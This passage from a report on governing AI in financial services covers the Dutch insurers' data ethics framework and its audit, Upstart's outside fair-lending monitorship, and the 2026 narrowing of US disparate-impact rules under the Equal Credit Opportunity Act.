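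The Cyber Risk Institute also tries to influence public standards. Its *Response to Consultation* asked the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities internationally, to cite the institute's framework. It also asked the board to put less weight on showing exactly how a model reaches a decision and more on governance, testing and monitoring. There is a sound technical case for this shift, since nobody can fully explain some advanced models, but it would do little for refused borrowers who want a reason.

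### The Dutch insurers' ethical framework

Dutch insurers have accepted a stronger commitment. Their association's ethical framework for data-driven decisions has bound all members since January 2021. Members agreed to avoid any technique that conflicts with the framework's principles, even a lawful one, and customers can complain to an independent tribunal, according to the Dutch Association of Insurers (2021). The foundation Stichting toetsing verzekeraars checks compliance on the association's behalf. It sets its own tests, but only after discussing drafts with the association's committees.

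Stichting toetsing verzekeraars' *Ethisch Kader voor datagedreven toepassingen* (2023) reports the foundation's first audit. Of the association's 123 members, 86 asked for and got an exemption, mostly because they believed they had no applications that the framework covered. Each insurer made that judgement itself. The auditors found seemingly similar applications that one insurer had included and another had left out, and they declined to say whether the sector as a whole complied.

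The 37 insurers that did take part hold 82% of the market, so the exemptions left out fewer customers than the number of firms suggests. The auditors visited them, interviewed staff and examined one of the riskier applications at each. They scored each requirement zero, one or two:

- Three insurers scored zero on at least one essential requirement. Two improved enough to pass a second check, and the third declined one and so failed to comply.
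- Twenty-five scored zero somewhere, mostly on requirements that weren't essential.
- Thirty-one had room to improve on essential requirements. Partial compliance was enough to pass.
- None earned full marks.

All three insurers that first failed lacked adequate internal control and accountability for their AI. Transparency and accountability were the weakest areas overall.

These results are more informative than a register of signatures, because auditors examined the insurers. But the auditors mostly checked whether insurers had policies and procedures, and didn't measure whether customers in different groups got fair prices. The association's own guide, Verbond van Verzekeraars' *Toelichting Ethisch Kader 2025* (2025), acknowledges that the framework has no directly testable requirements. It leaves each insurer to decide when it can be sure enough that an application doesn't encourage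 discrimination.

The audit led to changes. Since January 2025 insurers have had to keep a register of the applications the framework covers, which should make it harder for them to claim they have none. The association also clarified that the framework can cover systems that only select cases for a person to review. If an algorithm keeps picking out certain ethnic groups as possible fraudsters, the results will be skewed even if a human investigates every case. The foundation scheduled its second audit for December 2025 to March 2026.

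Repeated checks can improve compliance, as another Dutch code shows. Verbond van Verzekeraars' *Verslag Verantwoording Zelfregulering* (2024) reports that when the foundation first tested 34 insurers on their code for legal expenses cover, 21% complied. After a follow-up, 74% did. Insurers that still hadn't acted received written warnings. Many of the faults were easy to fix, such as a complaints procedure that customers couldn't find on the website, so insurers would probably take longer to correct a biased pricing model.

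The association is open about its political motive. EU law treats AI that prices life and health insurance as high-risk, but not AI that prices property insurance. The guide tells members that the sector must show it uses AI responsibly if property insurance is to stay out of that category. Ayres and Braithwaite would have expected this. In May 2026, Hanzo van Beusekom, a board member of the Dutch conduct supervisor, made the threat of political intervention explicit when he asked insurers whether they wanted to steer or be steered (*Speech van Hanzo van Beusekom*, 2026).

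He also praised the framework but wondered whether the growing number of foreign insurers in the Dutch market would follow it. In its *Jaarplan 2026*, the Verbond van Verzekeraars says it wants the framework to apply to every insurer active in that market. The association can't bind firms that never joined, so it would need their consent or help from a public authority.

### Published principles and actual practice

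Few public studies compare what banks promise about AI with how their models treat customers. The 2026 UK survey found that more firms have AI policies than regularly monitor their systems. However, the survey relies on firms' own answers, and a firm without regular monitoring may still treat customers well.

In *Beware the gap*, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (2024) reviewed 624 uses of AI at 23 banks, lenders, insurers and financial advisers. Nearly half of the firms had no policy that considered fairness or bias towards consumers, and even more had no policy on telling customers about the use of AI. The regulator was concerned that some firms were adopting AI faster than they were updating their controls.

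The Dutch central bank (DNB) planned a similar check for the second half of 2026. According to its *Toezichtkalender verzekeraars 2026*, it would examine whether selected insurers had AI policies and applied them. DNB's concern is prudential risk, so the check may show whether insurers follow their policies but not whether customers are better off. Finding that out would require access to the decisions firms make about customers. Outsiders rarely get this access unless a firm agrees, as the American lender Upstart did when it let an outside monitor test its model for racial disparities.

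## Upstart's agreement to outside testing for racial disparities

Upstart runs an online platform that uses machine learning to price and approve personal loans funded by partner banks and investors. In December 2020 it agreed to let Relman Colfax, a civil rights law firm, test its model for discrimination and publish reports. No regulator ordered the tests. Upstart agreed to them in a contract with two advocacy groups, the Student Borrower Protection Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, which works for racial justice. The groups promised not to sue Upstart while the contract lasted.

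### The dispute over education data

Upstart considers applicants' education as well as their credit records, partly so that it can lend to people with short credit histories. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021), the first of four public reports with that title, describes the dispute this caused. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center published loan quotes from Upstart's website for a 24-year-old New Yorker who wanted to refinance $30,000 of student loans, with only the university changed between applications. A graduate of Howard University, which is historically Black, would have paid $3,499 more over the life of the loan than a graduate of New York University.

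Upstart replied that changes to its model and to the test applicant's credit report during the two and a half months of testing explained about half of the difference. The Center disputed the point about the credit report. Even if Upstart was right, those changes did not explain the other half.

Members of the U.S. Senate asked Upstart and five other companies how they used education data. Upstart's answers showed that it sorted about 2,700 colleges into eight groups, mainly by the average admission test scores of their new students. More than 95% of historically Black colleges fell in the bottom half.

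Before the testing began, Upstart switched to grouping colleges by their graduates' incomes. It also adjusted the income figures for colleges where at least 80% of students belong to one minority group. If graduates of such a college earn 10% more than the average for those colleges, the model now treats them as earning 10% more than the average for all colleges. Relman Colfax tested only the revised model, so its results can't show how much these changes helped.

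### What the contract required

The contract, NAACP Legal Defense Fund's *Auditing Agreement* (2020), divided the work as follows:

- Upstart gave Relman Colfax the data and documents it needed, but could withhold source code that the tests didn't require.
- Upstart paid for the work, up to $1.75 million, whatever the firm found.
- The firm had the final say over its reports after hearing everyone's comments. The two groups saw the detailed results in confidence, but the public versions couldn't include Upstart's actual scores.
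- Upstart had to adopt the firm's recommendations within a commercially reasonable time. It could choose its own technical method if that achieved the same improvement.

Upstart's duty to adopt recommendations was weak because the groups had agreed not to ask a court to enforce the contract. If Upstart refused a recommendation, they could only end the contract, which would free them to sue for discrimination. Their leverage therefore depended on how strong their discrimination case was.

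A federal regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), was also involved, though less forcefully. In 2017 it sent Upstart a letter saying that it had no present intention of taking fair-lending action over the model. In its application for a second letter, Upstart (2020) said that it had given the CFPB information about the model every quarter since then. The CFPB granted the second letter the day before Upstart signed the contract, on condition that Upstart test its model and research less discriminatory versions. While the letters were in force, a private lawsuit was probably a more serious threat to Upstart than action by the CFPB.

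### Looking for proxies

Lenders may not use race or a close proxy for it in a credit model. Relman Colfax considered an input a close proxy if it was useful solely or largely because it correlated with a protected trait.

Upstart doesn't record applicants' race, so the testers estimated it from surnames and neighbourhoods. Someone with an estimated 50% chance of being Black and 50% chance of being white counted as half an applicant in each group.

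For Relman Colfax's second report (2021), the testers built models that tried to predict borrowers' race from all of Upstart's inputs. If the inputs predicted race well, some of them might be proxies. Relman Colfax's third report (2022) covers the same test for sex and age. The scores below run from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect prediction:

| Trait | Guessing from each group's share of borrowers | Simple linear model | Model made of decision trees |
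|---|---|---|---|
| Race and national origin | 0.434 | 0.495 | 0.480 |
| Sex | 0.649 | 0.748 | 0.694 |
| Age 62 or over | 0.062 | 0.557 | 0.538 |

The inputs predicted race only slightly better than guessing, and no single input stood out. The firm also judged the inputs' improvement over guessing sex too small to matter, but that judgment is more debatable.

The inputs clearly did reveal age, so the testers needed another test for it. They retrained Upstart's model on younger borrowers alone and on older borrowers alone, with and without the suspicious inputs. If everyone in the data is under 62, an input can't improve predictions by showing who is over 62. The inputs still improved the predictions a little, so they weren't acting only as proxies for age. Upstart nonetheless agreed to limit some of them further. One way is to treat alike everyone who graduated more than a certain number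 of years ago.

The firm concluded that it had no quantitative evidence of close proxies. Its tests couldn't rule them out, however, because they couldn't detect when a machine-learning model combined several harmless inputs into something that reveals race. In the parties' closing statement, the Student Borrower Protection Center's *Independent Monitor Ends Oversight of Upstart Network Amid Impasse* (2024), Upstart's Nat Hoopes went further than the evidence when he said the monitor had confirmed that the model had no variables that "implicate" race, national origin, sex or age.

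### Measuring the approval gap

A model without proxies can still approve groups at very different rates. Relman Colfax measured this with the adverse impact ratio, the approval rate of a protected group divided by that of the comparison group. If a lender approves 45% of Black applicants and 60% of white applicants, the ratio is 0.75.

The firm looked for alternatives only if a gap was both statistically significant (unlikely to be due to chance) and practically significant (big enough to matter). For statistical significance, it required the gap to be more than two standard errors from zero, and for practical significance, it required a ratio below 0.90.

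Suppose a lender approves 50% of 10,000 men and 48% of 10,000 women. The gap is about 2.8 standard errors, so it is probably real, but the ratio of women's approval rate to men's is 0.96, and the firm would not pursue the gap. If another lender approves 50% of 100 men and 40% of 100 women, the ratio is 0.80, but the gap is about 1.4 standard errors and could easily be chance.

American employment regulators use a looser rule of thumb, 0.80. Relman Colfax chose 0.90 partly because a lender can test changes to an automated model much more easily than an employer can test changes to a hiring process. A threshold also makes it easier to help the worst-treated group. In one of the firm's examples, an alternative model raises the ratio for Black applicants from 0.68 to 0.88 but lowers the ratio for women from 0.99 to 0.98. Without a threshold, the small loss for women could rule out the alternative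 model despite the large gain for Black applicants.

In data from early 2021, late 2021 and early 2022, Black applicants were the only group whose ratio was below 0.90. Black, Hispanic and female applicants also faced somewhat higher interest rates, though the gaps were below the firm's threshold. Hoopes overstated this result too when he said the monitor had confirmed that the model "does not lead to pricing disparities".

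Because the contract kept Upstart's scores confidential, the public can't tell whether the ratio for Black applicants was 0.89 or 0.50. The firm also didn't adjust for differences in creditworthiness, with good reason, since adjusting for credit scores would assume that no fairer way to score applicants exists. But without that adjustment, the gap doesn't show that Upstart broke the law, and the firm said it often found such gaps in other lenders' models. Upstart similarly called the gap "an industry-wide challenge driven by decades of racial inequities" in National Mortgage News' *Upstart says its improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*.

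### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Two models can be equally accurate and still treat groups differently. For example, each might be right about 80 of 100 applicants but wrong about a different 20. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that an equally accurate but less discriminatory model therefore almost always exists. They want the law to make lenders look for one, because a lender has the data and already tries many versions of its model, while a refused applicant lacks the data and skills.

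The search at Upstart had four steps:

1. The testers used a computer search to find promising combinations of inputs to leave out.
2. They adjusted the settings that control how the model learns, then retrained it.
3. They measured the errors and approval ratios of each new version.
4. They ruled out versions that created a practically significant gap for another group or made an existing one significantly worse.

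The testers used estimates of race to choose between versions, but none of the versions used race to assess applicants.

Most versions failed because their errors were too large or their approval gaps were no smaller. Relman Colfax focused on two versions, Model 2 and Model 4. Upstart measures error in points, using a confidential formula that covers defaults and early repayment.

| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
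|---|---|---|
| Average error | 4.8 points higher | 15.3 points higher |
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Higher | Higher still, at least 0.90 |
| Applicants who accept a loan | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit of banks and investors | 3.6% lower | 12.2% lower |

Upstart earns a fee on each accepted loan, so either model would have increased its income, while its partners expected to earn less. The profit estimates are probably too pessimistic, since they assume that Upstart's existing model predicts perfectly. That model overestimated defaults in a sample of past loans, which suggests that some refused applicants would have repaid.

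The firm would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart updated its own model before the analysis was finished. The firm instead recommended that Upstart use the same method for future versions and adopt any suitable alternative it found.

### How accurate an alternative must be

Upstart and Relman Colfax never agreed on how much accuracy a lender should give up for a smaller racial gap in approval rates. A hypothetical example shows why this mattered. Model A approves 40% of one group and 28% of another, a ratio of 0.70. Model B approves 39% and 32%, a ratio of 0.82. With 1,000 applicants from each group, switching from A to B would add 40 approvals in the second group and remove 10 in the first.

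Model B is slightly less accurate, however. The lender tests both models on the same five batches of past loans and gets these errors:

| Batch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 470 | 490 | 500 | 510 | 530 | 500 |
| Model B | 476 | 494 | 505 | 514 | 536 | 505 |
| Difference | 6 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 5 |

Model A's errors vary so much between batches that its average error has a standard error of 10 points, the same as Relman Colfax calculated for Upstart's real model. The firm would therefore expect A's average error on similar data to fall between 490 and 510 about 68% of the time. Model B's average of 505 is within that range, so the lender should adopt B.

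Upstart would look at the differences between the two models. B is worse on every batch, by four to six points. The average difference is five points, with a standard error of less than half a point. This difference is almost certainly not due to chance, so the lender should keep A. B would have passed if the difference had been small or erratic enough to be due to chance.

Both calculations are correct. Some batches are hard for any model to predict, which makes A's average error uncertain. But B is tested on the same batches, so the uncertainty largely cancels out when the lender compares the two.

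Upstart's method is the better way to find out which model is more accurate. The company also had a commercial reason to insist on accuracy, since it depends on banks and investors who could take their money elsewhere if loans performed worse than promised. It would usually update its model for a gain of a single point, so it had some reason to consider a loss of 4.8 points important. In American Banker's *In AI-based lending, is there an accuracy vs. fairness tradeoff?* (2024), Hoopes added that bank regulators had given no sign they would accept worse predictions of default. He recalled the subprime mortgage crisis, when lenders stopped caring whether borrowers could repay.

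Relman Colfax replied that a real difference can still be too small to matter. Federal credit rules then required an alternative to serve the lender's legitimate needs reasonably well compared with the existing model. The CFPB removed that test in 2026. The firm argued that Upstart had accepted a range of possible results when it launched its model, so it had little basis for rejecting an alternative likely to perform within that range. Model 2 was also essentially as good as Upstart's model at predicting defaults alone, which weakens the comparison with subprime lending.

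The firm had some evidence that small differences in error between models shrink in practice. It trained a simplified version of Upstart's model and a fairer alternative on loans made before December 2018. On other loans from the same period, the alternative's error was 8.9 points higher than the simplified model's. On loans from early 2019, it was only 0.4 points higher, and the alternative did better on two of the five batches. But the firm had used later data to decide which inputs to drop, which may have helped the alternative, and it advised caution about the results.

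Relman Colfax's strongest argument, made in its final report (2024), was that testing could become "window-dressing" under a strict rule against any loss of accuracy. A lender builds its model to score as well as possible on one measure of accuracy, so a fairer version will usually score a little worse. A lender that rejects every such version can keep running elaborate tests and rarely change its model.

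A weakness of the firm's own rule is that the width of its range depends on how the lender tests the model. With five batches, the range was 10 points either side of the average. With the 15 that Upstart used, it would be closer to five, though the firm thought five was probably too narrow. The cost of a less accurate model doesn't change with the number of batches. A limit on lost profit would address that cost more directly, but someone would have to make a value judgment about how much profit a lender should give up for 40 more approvals.

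The research on alternative models doesn't answer that question either. Black and colleagues count two models as equally accurate if their scores are within some margin that suits the context, which leaves the size of the margin open. According to *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025), some lenders accept an alternative within one or two percentage points of the original model's accuracy. Others accept one that falls within the original model's margin of error, or one that is less accurate but still beats an earlier version of the lender's own system.

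Relman Colfax admitted that a court might agree with Upstart. This weakened the threat of a lawsuit, since Upstart could refuse the recommendation and still have a reasonable chance of winning. The parties announced their impasse on 27 March 2024, as the monitorship ended, and mentioned no plans to sue in their joint statement.

### What Upstart changed

Upstart adopted nearly all of the other recommendations. It now searches for alternatives whenever a group's ratio is significantly below 0.90, and uses the firm's method to check for proxies. These are worthwhile changes to Upstart's process, but the reports contain no figures on whether its approval gap shrank.

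Upstart also adopted a method based on adversarial debiasing, an existing technique that uses a second model to find gaps between groups and help reduce them. Upstart said the method could reduce gaps substantially, but Relman Colfax didn't verify the claim. Because of the cost, Upstart planned to use it for approval gaps only when a ratio fell below 0.80. In the invented example, Upstart would use it on Model A, with a ratio of 0.70, but not on Model B, with 0.82, unless B also overestimated the second group's risk of default. Relman Colfax wanted Upstart to use it for any ratio below 0.90.

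Upstart offered another remedy, a programme of lower interest rates for disadvantaged applicants, targeted by neighbourhood. The law allows such programmes, but each partner bank would have decided whether to take part. The two groups and the monitor declined to endorse the programme or help design it.

The public reports have probably had more influence outside Upstart. In a joint press release from the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2021), Hoopes hoped the reports would guide all lenders. Relman Colfax later knew of private companies that had used them to improve their own testing. Few public documents explain in such detail how to test a real credit model for discrimination. But Relman Colfax suspected many other companies would have refused to share as much as Upstart did.

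All the parties wanted regulators to explain how lenders should look for alternatives and when they should adopt them. But Kareem Saleh, whose company FairPlay AI tests models for fairness, told American Banker that reasonable people could disagree about the accuracy dispute and that he didn't expect regulators to resolve it. Several other experts feared that lenders would game any fixed measures of accuracy and fairness, much as banks did when their own risk estimates determined how much capital they had to hold.

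Upstart and other companies now publish figures that compare AI lending with traditional methods. Upstart says its model approves 116% more Black applicants than a more traditional model would, at interest rates 36% lower. If that is right, many borrowers are better off, but the figures don't measure the racial disparities that Relman Colfax investigated. A lender could double its approvals for every group without changing the ratio between groups.

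Relman Colfax tested a version of the model that is long out of date. In its *2025 Annual Report*, Upstart highlights the release of Model 25 and tells shareholders that its business grows when its models get better at separating good risks from bad. The contract no longer gives anyone outside the company a right to test those models.

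## US law against credit discrimination and its narrowing in 2026

The advocacy groups' leverage over Upstart came from the threat of a lawsuit, mainly under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Congress passed the Act in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status, and in 1976 added race, colour, religion, national origin, age, income from public assistance and the good-faith use of consumer credit rights. The Act covers both business and personal loans, whether a loan officer or a model makes the decision. That makes it the closest thing the United States has to a binding ethical standard for AI in lending.

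The CFPB writes Regulation B, which implements the Act. Several federal agencies enforce the Act, and refused applicants can also sue. An applicant who wins recovers actual losses and legal costs. Punitive damages are capped at $10,000 for an individual and, for a class action, at $500,000 or 1% of the lender's net worth, whichever is less. Punitive damages that small would do little to deter a lender that earns $10 million from an unfair input, so deterrence depends mostly on customers' provable losses and on enforcement by the agencies.

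### Intent and effect

A lender breaks the Act if it deliberately treats applicants differently because of a protected trait. For almost fifty years, under Regulation B, it could also break the Act without intending to discriminate, through disparate impact. Regulators took that idea from employment law, where the Supreme Court ruled in 1971 against a power company that required diplomas and test scores for jobs that didn't need them.

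Courts usually apply the disparate-impact test in three steps. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for an overdraft, and 700 of the men and 560 of the women meet the minimum income of $40,000.

1. The applicant identifies the income rule as the cause of the gap and shows that the gap is large enough to matter. The adverse impact ratio here is 0.80.
2. The lender shows that the rule meets a legitimate business need, for example because people who earn less default more often on overdrafts of this size.
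3. The applicant shows that the lender could meet that need as well with a smaller gap. A limit on debt relative to income might approve 690 men and 640 women, with no more defaults.

An applicant who succeeds at the third step wins, even if the lender didn't intend to discriminate. The long argument over Upstart's model was about this step, and it showed that people can disagree widely about what "as well" means.

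The test matters more for machine learning than it did for loan officers. A developer who trains a model to minimise errors doesn't choose which proxies it uses, so there may be no discriminatory intent to prove.

### Reasons for refusal

A lender must normally notify a refused applicant within 30 days and either give the specific, principal reasons or explain how to get them. Under Regulation B, a low score isn't a sufficient reason, so the lender must name the factors that lowered it, but doesn't have to explain why they count.

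With an old-fashioned scorecard this is easy, because each factor adds or subtracts a fixed number of points. In a machine-learning model, the effect of one factor can depend on another. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with an estimated chance of default above 5%, and its model gives these estimates:

| Credit history | Card balance | Estimated chance of default |
|---|---|---|
| Long | Low | 3% |
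| Short | Low | 4% |
| Long | High | 4% |
| Short | High | 9% |

An applicant with a short history and a high balance gets 9%. Shapley values, a common method of explanation, average what each factor adds over every possible order of adding them. The calculation starts from the 3% applicant. A short history adds one point if it comes first and five if it comes second, and so does a high balance. Each factor therefore gets three of the six points, and the letter lists both.

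But if the lender compares the applicant with a typical one who has a long history and a high balance, the starting point is 4%. The short history then accounts for all five extra points, and the letter would cite only the short history. The official commentary on Regulation B lets lenders choose between comparison groups, so both letters could well comply. The first is much more useful to the applicant, because paying down the card would bring the estimate to 4% and get the loan approved, while building a longer history takes years.

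In Circular 2022-03, the CFPB told lenders that they may not use a complex algorithm if it leaves them unable to give specific and accurate reasons for an adverse credit decision. Circular 2023-03 added that ticking the nearest box on the CFPB's sample form isn't enough. For example, a lender that cuts someone's credit limit because of what they bought has to say more than "purchasing history".

Neither circular is a reliable guide to what the CFPB would do today, because circulars are guidance, and in May 2025 the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents and said it would issue new ones only where necessary. The duty to explain refusals doesn't depend on the circulars, so a lender that can't explain its model's refusals still breaks the law. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* lists the section on refusal notices among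 the parts that the bureau left unchanged in 2026.

### The Apple Card investigation

In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that his Apple Card credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Staff couldn't tell the couple why. Other customers reported similar gaps, and the New York State Department of Financial Services, which enforces the state's fair-lending law, opened an investigation into Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card.

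The department read thousands of pages of records, interviewed people who had complained, and analysed underwriting data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants. Its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) found no unlawful discrimination, either intentional or through disparate impact, and found that women and men with similar credit characteristics had received similar results. In the individual cases, the bank could cite factors such as credit scores, debts and missed payments. Many spouses had assumed that shared finances entitled them to equal credit limits, but the bank assessed each person's own record.

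The investigation shows the value of giving public authorities the power to demand a bank's data. Critics had a few striking anecdotes, and only an authority with that power could check whether those cases were typical.

The conclusion depends on what the department held constant. A woman may have a thin credit record because the household's accounts were in her husband's name, and a comparison of people with similar records can't reveal that disadvantage. Relman Colfax declined to adjust Upstart's approval gaps for credit scores for a similar reason. The department described its inquiry as a reminder that unequal access to credit persisted decades after the Act was passed.

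It also criticised the card's customer service and lack of transparency, and problems of that kind outlasted the suspicion of bias. In October 2024 the CFPB ordered Apple and Goldman Sachs to pay more than $89 million in penalties and refunds, mainly for mishandling customers' transaction disputes.

### The Earnest settlement

Massachusetts brought a case with a different ending. In July 2025 its attorney general announced that Earnest Operations, a student loan company, would pay $2.5 million to settle allegations about its underwriting. The state alleged that:

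- Earnest's model for refinancing student loans used the average default rate of each applicant's college, which made approval less likely and terms worse for Black and Hispanic applicants. The company had stopped doing this in 2017.
- Until 2023 an automatic rule refused applicants who weren't citizens and lacked a green card.
- Earnest didn't test its models for disparate impact, and trained some of them on employees' discretionary decisions.
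- Some refusal letters gave inaccurate reasons.

The first allegation resembles the dispute over Upstart's education data. Two graduates with the same income and spotless record could get different decisions because of how other people from their colleges had repaid. A college's average repayment record may well help predict default, so a court would have had to apply the second and third steps of the test, but Earnest settled and no court did.

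The settlement requires Earnest to set up written policies, internal controls and regular fair-lending tests for its models, and to report to the attorney general. These duties will probably matter more than the payment. The state treated the lack of testing as a failing in itself, which comes close to what Coglianese and Lazer call management-based regulation, with a penalty attached. The state relied on state consumer protection law as well as the federal Act, and its use of state law became important nine months later.

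### What studies of lending gaps have found

The best-known study of algorithms and mortgage prices is *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (2022), by Bartlett, Morse and colleagues. They separated discrimination from risk by using the way American mortgages are guaranteed. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-backed companies, guarantee many mortgages against default and set the charge mainly by a grid of credit scores and loan sizes relative to the value of the house. A lender that sells them a loan no longer bears the risk of default. So if two borrowers are in the same cell of the grid and one pays a higher rate, the difference can't be compensation for that risk.

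Black and Hispanic borrowers paid higher rates than equivalent borrowers, at a cost of more than $450 million a year across loans backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA). Online lenders that relied on algorithms had rate gaps about as large as other lenders' on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac loans, but smaller gaps on FHA loans from 2009 to 2015 and on FHA refinancing in 2018 and 2019. An earlier draft put the cost at $765 million and reported 40% less discrimination by algorithmic lenders. Those figures still circulate, but the published results are less favorable to algorithmic lenders.

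Bhutta and Hizmo (2021) challenged this kind of finding in *Do Minorities Pay More for Mortgages?* Borrowers can pay an upfront fee, known as points, to get a lower rate. In a sample of FHA loans from 2014 and 2015, they found that minority borrowers paid higher rates but fewer points, and the two differences cancelled out. A gap in interest rates alone may therefore reflect a choice to pay less upfront and more later. Their data didn't include loans backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, so the dispute is only partly settled.

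Two other studies differ on how automation affects minority borrowers. In *Predictably Unequal* (2022), Fuster and colleagues replaced a traditional model of mortgage default with machine learning and found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely to gain from the change. In *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* (2024), Howell and colleagues studied government-guaranteed emergency loans to small businesses during the pandemic and found that banks lent more to Black-owned firms after automating their processing. The most likely explanation for the difference is that automation helps where the problem is a prejudiced or inattentive employee, and helps less where the data reflect past inequality.

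Language models are a newer worry. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (Bowen, Price and colleagues, 2024) tested several of them on real mortgage applications, with the stated race and credit score changed at random. The models recommended refusing Black applicants more often, and charging them higher interest rates, than otherwise identical white applicants. A Black applicant needed a credit score about 120 points higher for the same chance of approval. Telling the models to decide without bias removed the gap in approvals and reduced the gap in interest rates.

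These results are partly out of date because developers have replaced those models several times. The experiment also gave the models each applicant's race, which a lawful lender wouldn't do, so the simple remedy may not work against proxies for race. A lender that wants to use a 2026 model for underwriting would have to repeat the test with names, postcodes and colleges in place of race.

### The rule of April 2026

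In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. That November the CFPB proposed removing it from Regulation B. The agency received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the proposal unchanged. The final rule, the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), appeared on 22 April and took effect on 21 July.

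| | Before 21 July 2026 | Since |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral practice with unequal effects | Could break the law unless fairer means wouldn't meet the business need as well | Lawful, unless the lender uses it as an intentional proxy |
| Discouraging people from applying | Covered statements and also practices, such as where a lender puts its branches | Covers only words and images, and only if the lender knows or should know how a reasonable person would take them |
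| Special credit programmes run for profit | Could use race or sex to decide who qualifies | May not use race, colour, national origin or sex |
| Reasons for refusal | Specific and principal | Unchanged |

The bureau argues that the wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not cover disparate impact. The Supreme Court has accepted disparate-impact claims under laws that refer to the results of an action. For example, employers may not "otherwise adversely affect" a worker's status because of race, and the Fair Housing Act forbids making a home "otherwise unavailable" on racial grounds. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act only forbids lenders to "discriminate" against an applicant "on the basis of" a protected trait, which the bureau reads as referring to motive. The bureau also raises a constitutional concern that lenders who fear liability for unequal results will start to balance those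 results by race.

Opponents had several replies, and the CFPB answered most of them:

- The Supreme Court used "on the basis of" in the 1971 employment case, and Congress chose the same words three years later. The bureau replied that the Court had used them interchangeably with "because of".
- A Senate report from 1976 left agencies "free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices". The bureau replied that Congress votes on statutes, not on committee reports.
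- The Act makes punitive damages depend partly on how far a violation was intentional, so some violations must be unintentional. The bureau replied that intent comes in degrees, down to recklessness.
- Courts have accepted the older reading for decades. The bureau counted two appeals courts that had adopted it, one in a decision later vacated on other grounds, and two that had assumed it without deciding. It considered their reasoning thin.

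The most difficult precedent for the bureau concerns another section of the Fair Housing Act, which forbids mortgage lenders to "discriminate" because of race and doesn't mention effects. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that this section nevertheless covers disparate impact. The bureau replies that the housing law also contains an exemption for appraisers, which would be pointless if only intent mattered, and that the credit law has no such exemption. This is a respectable argument, but it implies that nearly identical words cover disparate impact for a mortgage and not for a car loan.

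The bureau also gave the 1976 committee reports little weight on disparate impact, but used a conference statement from the same year to justify tighter conditions on special credit programmes. It explained that the statutory text on those programmes is open-ended and the text on discrimination isn't. But this assumes that the discrimination text is clear, which is the point the two sides dispute.

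Many commenters warned that intent is especially hard to prove when an AI model makes the decision. The bureau replied that lenders remain liable for proxies they design or apply with the intention of favouring or harming a group, and that disparate-impact liability might hinder AI that widens access to credit. The first reply does not address proxies that arise without intent. For example, a model trained to predict default could rely on a combination of phone type, shopping hours and postcode that also tracks race. Because nobody designed that proxy, an applicant would have little evidence of intent, even if another model would have predicted default just as well without it.

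### What survives in housing and state law

People can still bring disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act over mortgages and other loans secured by a home or used to improve one. The housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its disparate-impact regulation, but NCLC points out that the 2015 Supreme Court decision allowing these claims rests on the statute.

State law fills part of the remaining gap. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, a law firm's guide, cites New York and Illinois as examples of states whose laws allow disparate-impact claims over credit. New York's financial regulator reminded lenders of this on the day the federal rule appeared, and Maryland strengthened its housing law a month later.

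Applicants for personal loans, car loans and credit cards in states without a similar law therefore lost the most protection. Small unsecured loans are also among the easiest for a lender to automate, so protection is weakest for loans that a model is likely to approve or reject without human review.

Lenders are challenging state rules too. The Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike down New Jersey's disparate-impact rule, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious decisions that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). Federal agencies have almost entirely stopped enforcing against disparate impact. The OCC had already told its examiners to stop looking for it, and the Federal Trade Commission ended its own enforcement in August (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't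 enforce disparate impact*).

Two lawsuits seek to overturn the CFPB's rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance, another advocacy group and two compliance companies filed the first in Washington on 27 May, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Consumer advocacy groups and other plaintiffs challenge CFPB's Regulation B Subpart A* (2026). Relman Colfax, the firm that tested Upstart's model, is among their lawyers. The plaintiffs object to the bureau's reading of the statute, its cost analysis and its 32-day comment period. They didn't ask the judge to suspend the rule while the case proceeds, Consumer Finance Monitor reports, and both sides have agreed to seek a ruling without a trial.

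The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second suit on 29 October. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) sets out their case against all three changes. Their lawyers include the Legal Defense Fund, one of the two groups that signed the contract with Upstart.

In 2024 the Supreme Court ended the practice of judges deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, so a court could restore the older interpretation of the Act even if the CFPB never does. Individual borrowers can make the same argument in their own cases, but they face an extra obstacle because the Act protects a lender that followed an official rule in good faith, even if a court later finds the rule invalid.

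This history weakens the claim that binding rules are more durable than industry codes. The CFPB ended a standard that had been in place since 1977 just over eight months after proposing the change, without a vote in Congress. But the bureau had to publish its reasons, answer objections and defend itself in court. A trade association doesn't have to do any of this to loosen its code, and the banking agencies didn't have to when they replaced SR 11-7.

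### Whether lenders kept testing

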